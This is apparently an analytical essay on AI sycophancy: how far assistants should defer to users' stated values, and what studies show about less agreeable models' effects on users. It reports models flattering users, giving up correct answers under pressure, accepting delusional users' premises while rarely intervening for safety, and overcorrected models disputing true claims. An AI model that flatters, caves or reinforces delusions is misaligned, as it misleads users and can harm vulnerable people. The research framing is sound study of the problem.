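Lang calls the practical version of this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep the values a user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she says she values now. He imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be. The user asks whether to eat a meat dish a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she is.

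Suppose an adviser thinks a user wants to be a vegetarian, but she now says she doesn't. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may really have changed her mind, or she may still want to be a vegetarian and be disowning the aim because the food smells good. If the adviser always holds her to that aim, it will miss real changes of mind, and if it always defers to what she says now, it will help her make excuses. The same problem arises when someone announces after a bad day at work that she no longer cares about financial security.

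Lang calls his solution co-reasoning. The adviser supports by default the values that the user endorses on reflection, and asks about apparent changes. It might ask what happened at work that day, or whether she has felt like this before. It asks for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and hard to account for. The user has to defend only the claim that her new values are now hers, not the values themselves. The adviser can't overrule her decision.

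This seems better than either extreme, but it isn't neutral. Users have to explain only changes in their values, so the questioning favours older values over newer ones. The adviser also has to tell weakness of will from a change of heart, and the signs are unreliable. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed one's principles may be evidence of weakness. Yet he also cites Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, although the principles he betrays are wrong. People also tend to trust machines too much, and Lang accepts that an adviser's description of who someone wants to be could become self-fulfilling. He claims only a "qualified" neutrality for personalized advice, because its designers must rely on some theory of how values change.

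### When the user asks for support

Sometimes a user knows that she wants encouragement. Suppose the user with a year's savings and three signed contracts asks the assistant for a pep talk before she tells her manager. A list of twelve risks would not help her, and her situation warrants encouragement. The pep talk is also unlikely to mislead her about the evidence, since she asked for one side and has no reason to treat the reply as an impartial assessment.

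The post *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recommends something similar for political questions. The assistant would first give a neutral answer and then offer several labelled perspectives, instead of inferring the user's politics from her history and quietly adapting to them. The post cites a related exception in US government guidance that permits partisan judgements in a model's answers if the user prompts them or can readily see them.

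Deference is easier to defend when a user has openly asked for it, but it can still do harm. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can sway political decisions even when people know about the bias. The post raises the concern that users may rarely open the menu, or may choose one perspective and end up in an echo chamber. A request is also limited in scope, since someone who asks for encouragement before Monday's meeting hasn't asked the assistant to make her steadily more certain over the following year. To respect that limit, an assistant would need to know how she wants her preferences to develop, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge their model cannot directly represent.

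### A default that isn't neutral

Developers' lack of authority, the risk of uniform opinion, and some users' wish to make their own decisions are all reasons not to steer users. They are reasons to prefer an agreeing assistant to a balanced one only if balance also imposes the developer's values, which it does to some extent. Fisher and colleagues admit that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and that giving a weak view as much space as a strong one can mislead people. They also found that models can give balanced answers. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in reply to 99.3% of their political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8%. However, GPT-4o labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement.

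Deference requires judgement too, because the developer of a deferential assistant still has to decide whether a passing doubt counts as the user's view, whether a resolution she made last year outweighs her current mood, and whether to respect her hopeful forecasts as much as her tastes. These questions hardly arise when she is choosing the colour of a logo, because she knows best and can change her mind later. They matter much more if she is about to give up her income based on facts she hasn't checked and a preference she is still forming. An assistant could leave her to weigh security against independence without letting her enthusiasm determine which facts it presents. This would still influence her, but it would avoid steering her about as well as agreement does.

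A defender of deference could make the weaker claim that it changes people less than the alternatives do. Conlon and Schwardmann's results give this some support, because their more sycophantic assistant changed the gap between people's choices less than the default assistant did. But it also made people more confident in their initial leaning, and the default assistant's larger effect seems to have come partly from telling people things they had overlooked. Many users would presumably prefer that influence to being left with their initial leaning.

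## What reducing sycophancy does to users' preferences

A developer who makes an assistant agree less has to choose what it writes instead, and those replies will influence users too. Most tests of ways to reduce sycophancy measure only the model's answers. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also measured the effects on users. They found that a less agreeable assistant lowered some people's confidence and moved opinions in one direction, and people liked it less.

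### Four replacements for agreement

If a developer removes the praise from the reply to the user who is thinking of leaving her job, the assistant could instead give both sides, challenge her, ask her questions or offer its own assessment of the plan.

A balanced reply lists reasons for leaving and reasons for staying. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right about why choices moved closer together, the reasons for staying are more likely to be new to her, so the reply will tend to move her towards staying. But balance works badly when one side is much stronger. If she has no savings and no customers, listing four points on each side would make a reckless plan look about as good as staying.

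An assistant that challenges every plan is as uninformative as one that praises every plan, although a challenging reply could expose a weakness she has missed. Suppose she treats each objection as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against her view. One objection then lowers her confidence from 60% to 50%. It would do the same to a user with three signed contracts, whose confidence was justified. If either of them then leaned towards staying, the assistant would object to that too.

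Questions such as "How long would your savings last?" draw on things only the user knows, and she can't mistake them for independent evidence. But a question about what she would enjoy could strengthen her leaning just by making her think about the attractions. Questions are also a poor way to tell her something she doesn't know, such as what health insurance would cost her.

Sycophancy can be replaced with an assessment, such as telling a user that their plan looks weak because nobody has paid for the product yet. Unlike routine praise or objections, an assessment should change with the quality of the plan. It is also the riskiest replacement if the model has a slant, because every user hears the same one. GPT-4o moved opinions about feminism in one direction even when researchers had not assigned it a stance.

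### Changing the model or its instructions

Some researchers alter the model itself. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes correcting a small number of neurons, the simple computing units inside a model, in two sizes of Google's Gemma-2. The method reduced flattery and deference on a test of how much a model favours the user's idea over somebody else's, and on a test of mirroring. But one variant did better on four tests with the larger model and worse with the smaller one. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that a dataset built to reduce sycophancy hardly changed whose number a model repeated. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction will work on another model or another kind of sycophancy.

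Instructions are an easier way to reduce sycophancy, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* includes two examples. The first is to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and to point out problems gently. The second is to put truthfulness and "useful disagreement" above the user's approval, and to raise flawed assumptions and stronger alternative interpretations. The first replaces agreement with the model's own judgement, while the second comes closer to having the model challenge the user. A developer who measured only how much each instruction reduced agreement would miss this difference.

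An instruction may also fail because of what the model assumes about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state these assumptions and compared them with the models' replies. Replies were more sycophantic when a model assumed that the user wanted objectivity, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In transcripts of delusional conversations, the assumptions they expected to encourage sycophancy grew stronger over time for both GPT-4o and Gemini. A remedy that works on a single reply might therefore weaken over a long chat. The researchers used the assumptions to reduce sycophancy, but they measured models' answers, not users' views.

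Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4 mini three sets of instructions and compared the resulting versions with the default model. The "objective" version put accuracy above agreement and kept its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

| Test of the model's answers | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
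|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Cleared both people in the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Was correct after repeated pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Gave warmer feedback after the user said they liked the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| Gave warmer feedback after the user said they disliked the work | 7.1% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

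Telling the model to be objective improved its results on every test in the table without noticeably changing its general knowledge. But the last two rows leave out ties, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would score 50% there, and the objective version still gave harsher feedback in about 93% of cases after a user expressed dislike. An assistant given the same instruction might stop praising a user's business plan but still agree with her low opinion of her job, which would also push her towards leaving.

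### Keeping the user's view out of the question

Another approach is to hide the user's leaning from the model. One way, as the title of the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* suggests, is for the user to ask a question instead of stating a view. She could replace "My job is going nowhere and I think I should start my business" with "What should someone with a steady job, a year's savings and no customers consider before starting a business?" A developer could also have the assistant draft its answer before it sees the user's view.

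Some users already check chatbots' answers for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described comparing several chatbots, changing how they framed a question and pretending to be somebody else. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately suggested bad business ideas and reported that it supported them anyway. People who post about flattery have already noticed it, so these posts provide little evidence of how many other users notice it.

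In Batista and Griffiths's number-rule experiment, people found the rule far more often when the examples did not depend on their guess. This is some evidence about how reducing sycophancy affects users' beliefs, but the puzzle had one right answer.

It is harder to keep the user's opinion out of a question about a career decision. The assistant needs to know about the savings and the contracts, but a phrase like "a job going nowhere" both describes her situation and suggests which way she is leaning. A memory profile may also reveal her leaning, even if she words the question carefully. And if she wants advice that reflects how much she values independence, the assistant has to know that she values it.

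### How users responded to less agreement

In the first of their two user studies, Naveed and Fain had 200 people in the United States discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of the four versions of the assistant for up to seven turns per topic and rated their opinion and confidence before and after.

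People changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version of the assistant they had. But compared with the default assistant, the objective one moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals. All three proposals called for a change to current practice, so an assistant that pointed out problems with them would tend to push their supporters towards disagreement. Naveed and Fain note that people who move towards disagreement are not necessarily moving towards a correct view.

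Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective assistant and 28% with the default one. This is weak evidence that removing agreement made opinions less likely to harden. Naveed and Fain present the figures as descriptive, and with about 150 discussions per version, the nine-point gap could be due to chance. Opinions hardened in 28% and 26% of discussions with the two sycophantic versions, no more often than with the default.

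Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions of the assistant. It fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6% for the default and 9.7% for the strongly sycophantic one, so the amount of agreement can't fully explain the drops. Every participant used an assistant, so the average rise may have had nothing to do with the AI.

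The clearest result is that people approved less of the objective assistant than of the default. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the default. Users did not value extra agreement in the economic tasks either. But people seem to mind losing the agreement they already get, so a developer who trains on users' ratings may undo a successful reduction in sycophancy.

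Naveed and Fain cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the assistant expressed it, because their instructions changed both. If people disliked how it was expressed, a developer could keep a warm tone and change only the content. Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right, so a warm tone may do little harm.

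In the second study, 198 other people drafted two emails complaining about headphones and noisy neighbours, got feedback from one of the assistants and revised them. People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, while those who used the default added nine. Another language model graded the final emails without information about which assistant each writer had used, and the grades did not differ significantly. The emails may have been too easy to write for better criticism to improve them.

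### Correcting too much

A model can lower its sycophancy score by rejecting claims that are true. If users make 100 claims and 70 are right, an assistant that accepts all 70 and 20 of the 30 wrong ones makes 20 mistakes. Suppose that, after a correction to reduce sycophancy, it accepts only five of the wrong claims but disputes 14 of the right ones. A test that used only wrong claims would show sycophancy falling by three quarters, but its total mistakes would fall only from 20 to 19.

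A model that ignored every objection would do well on the pressure test in Naveed and Fain's study, because the simulated user keeps pushing for an incorrect or alternative answer. To detect needless stubbornness, researchers also need cases where the model starts out wrong and the user corrects it.

A model can also give a vague answer instead of agreeing. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026), which tests models on 437 factual questions, counts this as sycophancy. Its criteria include calling a clear answer "nuanced", raising irrelevant exceptions that lend credibility to a false claim, and praising the user so warmly that the correction is hard to notice. These criteria suit questions with a known answer, but giving several views is not evasive when a user asks how much security ought to matter to her.

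The same behaviour can also have different consequences for different people. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined how chatbots respond to users with delusions and users in distress. The longer a chatbot went on accepting a delusional user's premises, the less it intervened for the user's safety (a correlation of −0.44). With users in distress, longer acceptance went with more intervention (+0.26). Training a model never to accept a user's premises might therefore make it worse at responding to distress, although correlations between parts of a model's replies can't establish this, and the researchers did not measure what happened to users.

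AI assistants have more often corrected delusional users too little than too much. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), eight models offered safety interventions in only about a third of the relevant turns across 16 simulated scenarios.

Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be misguided, because people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often look for affirmation. These users' posts show that they want affirmation, but not whether it helps them in the long run. One commenter with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied figures about illnesses without question, which kept the anxiety going.

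### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to act, included a default similar to the neutral fallback: "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). An agreeing assistant could move a user from 60% to 80% in favour of leaving and still literally follow this rule, because she would not have changed her mind in the ordinary sense.

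The Decoder reported that by February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Two months later, the company had to roll back GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, so writing down the aim was evidently not enough to achieve it. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

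OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. Models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can openly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one just because it infers the user would like to hear it.

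These rules imply that the model should rely on the evidence for facts, whatever the user hopes, but follow the user's own priorities and show her that it is doing so. For the user who is thinking of leaving her job, it might write that it has assumed independence matters more to her than a steady income, and ask whether that is right. She can then notice an assumption that would otherwise have shaped the reply without her knowledge.

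The example leaves out harder cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one overall and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Predictable hours are an easy priority to respect, but the example is less helpful to a model if the user valued security in March and independence in October. OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that style should adapt to each user and that users' feedback is evidence of what they prefer. If people rate a less agreeable assistant as less respectful, adapting to their feedback could bring back some of the agreement.

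Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's constitution*, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends its Claude models to have, and is the final authority for its other guidance and training. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and uses words normally reserved for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". This vocabulary suggests that Anthropic would have Claude rely largely on its own judgement instead of agreeing with users, which makes the quality of that judgement more important. OpenAI is moving in a similar direction, since it now wants its models to use good judgement where their instructions don't settle the matter.

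Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new training methods for this reason. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of OpenAI tests as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec. A model could pass all of them and still harden its users' views, because the tests examine only models.

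### A rule for each kind of question

How far an assistant should defer depends on whether the user is asking about a fact, a forecast, a personal value or a taste.

| Kind of question | Case for deferring | Case against deferring | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: would she lose her health insurance? | She may know her own contract better than the assistant does | Her opinion doesn't change the answer, and a mistake could be expensive | Answer from the evidence, and revise only for new evidence |
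| Forecast: will the business survive for three years? | She knows her trade and her customers | Her hopes may colour her estimate, and an echo of it adds no information | Give an estimate with reasons, and adjust it for what she knows but not for how keen she sounds |
| Personal value: how much is a steady income worth to her? | Nobody else has the authority to decide | She may be speaking from a passing mood, and agreement could entrench it | Leave the weighting to her, ask about it where it is unclear, and don't praise either answer |
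| Taste: should the logo be green? | She is the best judge, and can easily change it | Customers may find it hard to read | Do as she asks, and mention any practical problem |

Most real questions mix these. Suppose she asks, "Should I leave my job in March to start the business?" She earlier scored success at 100, failure at 0 and her present job at 40. She thinks the business has a 45% chance of success, so she prefers leaving by five points. The assistant, after looking at similar businesses and her own figures, puts the chance at 35%.

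If the assistant defers to her forecast, it will help her leave. If it takes over the whole decision, it may tell her to stay without knowing what her job is like. If it follows the rule, it will explain why it thinks 35% is more realistic, and add that at those odds leaving makes sense only if she scores her current job below 35, which depends on her values. Once she has decided, it can help with the resignation letter and the green logo without questioning the decision again.

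Some statements are hard to classify under this rule. "I'd be happier working for myself" sounds like a value, but later experience could prove it wrong, so the assistant should treat it as a forecast and may question it. The assistant also needs to separate the parts of a political opinion. A view on gun control, for example, combines claims about what a law would do with judgements about liberty and safety.

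The rule's main weakness is that the assistant decides what counts as a value and what counts as a factual error. A model that has learned to please could call an unrealistic forecast a personal value and leave it alone, while one with an agenda could treat a value as a factual error. The answer about the present job could also influence her, because once she hears that the threshold is 35, she might persuade herself that her job is worth only 30. The rule limits what the assistant tries to influence, so a developer would still have to find out what it influences in practice.

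### Measuring the change in users

LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment at MIT on two kinds of sycophancy. In numerical sycophancy, a model moves its answer closer to the user's belief. Verbal sycophancy consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. The researchers are varying both kinds in the assistant's answers and measuring how far people's opinions shift and how good their decisions are. If they vary one kind at a time, the experiment should help separate the effects of agreement from those of manner, which Naveed and Fain could not do.

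To find out what a correction does to preferences, researchers would also need a group without AI and a longer follow-up. One design would work as follows:

1. Recruit people who are weighing a real decision, such as whether to change jobs, with about as many leaning each way. Ask separately about their leaning, their certainty, their forecasts and how much they value things such as security.
2. Randomly assign them to one of seven groups. One spends a week without AI, doing whatever it would otherwise do. Another writes about the decision for as long as a chat would take, and gets no reply. The rest use a default assistant or a version that relies on balance, challenge, questions or its own judgement, all with the same warmth.
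3. Ask the same questions again afterwards. Then give everyone the same new evidence against their leaning, and record how far they move.
4. Repeat the questions a week and three months later, when people also report what they did.

The group without AI shows what each assistant adds to people's usual sources, and the writing group shows how much of the effect comes from thinking and putting thoughts into words. Researchers can use the new evidence to measure directly how much participants resist changing their minds. They could also ask about forecasts and values separately to tell whether someone had learned something about her business or come to care less about security.

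Researchers should report how far each person's answers move, as well as the average change, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average. Some of this movement is random. If people's answers move an average of eight points in either direction without AI and 14 with an assistant, only the extra six points are a sign of the assistant's influence.

Nobody can mark most of these decisions right or wrong, so participants should also judge some old business plans whose outcomes the researchers know. Suppose participants start 60% confident in every plan. If an assistant lowers their confidence to 45% for both the failures and the successes, it has made them more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. If it lowers their confidence to 45% for the failures but only to 58% for the successes, it has improved their judgement.

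The experiment would have to be large. Conlon and Schwardmann's default assistant narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about 0.2 standard deviations. If each person takes part in only one condition, the number needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{8\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Adjusting for each person's initial answers would reduce the number of people needed. If the initial and later answers correlate at 0.7, about 800 people per group would be enough, or 5,600 for all seven groups, plus extra to replace those who drop out during the three months.
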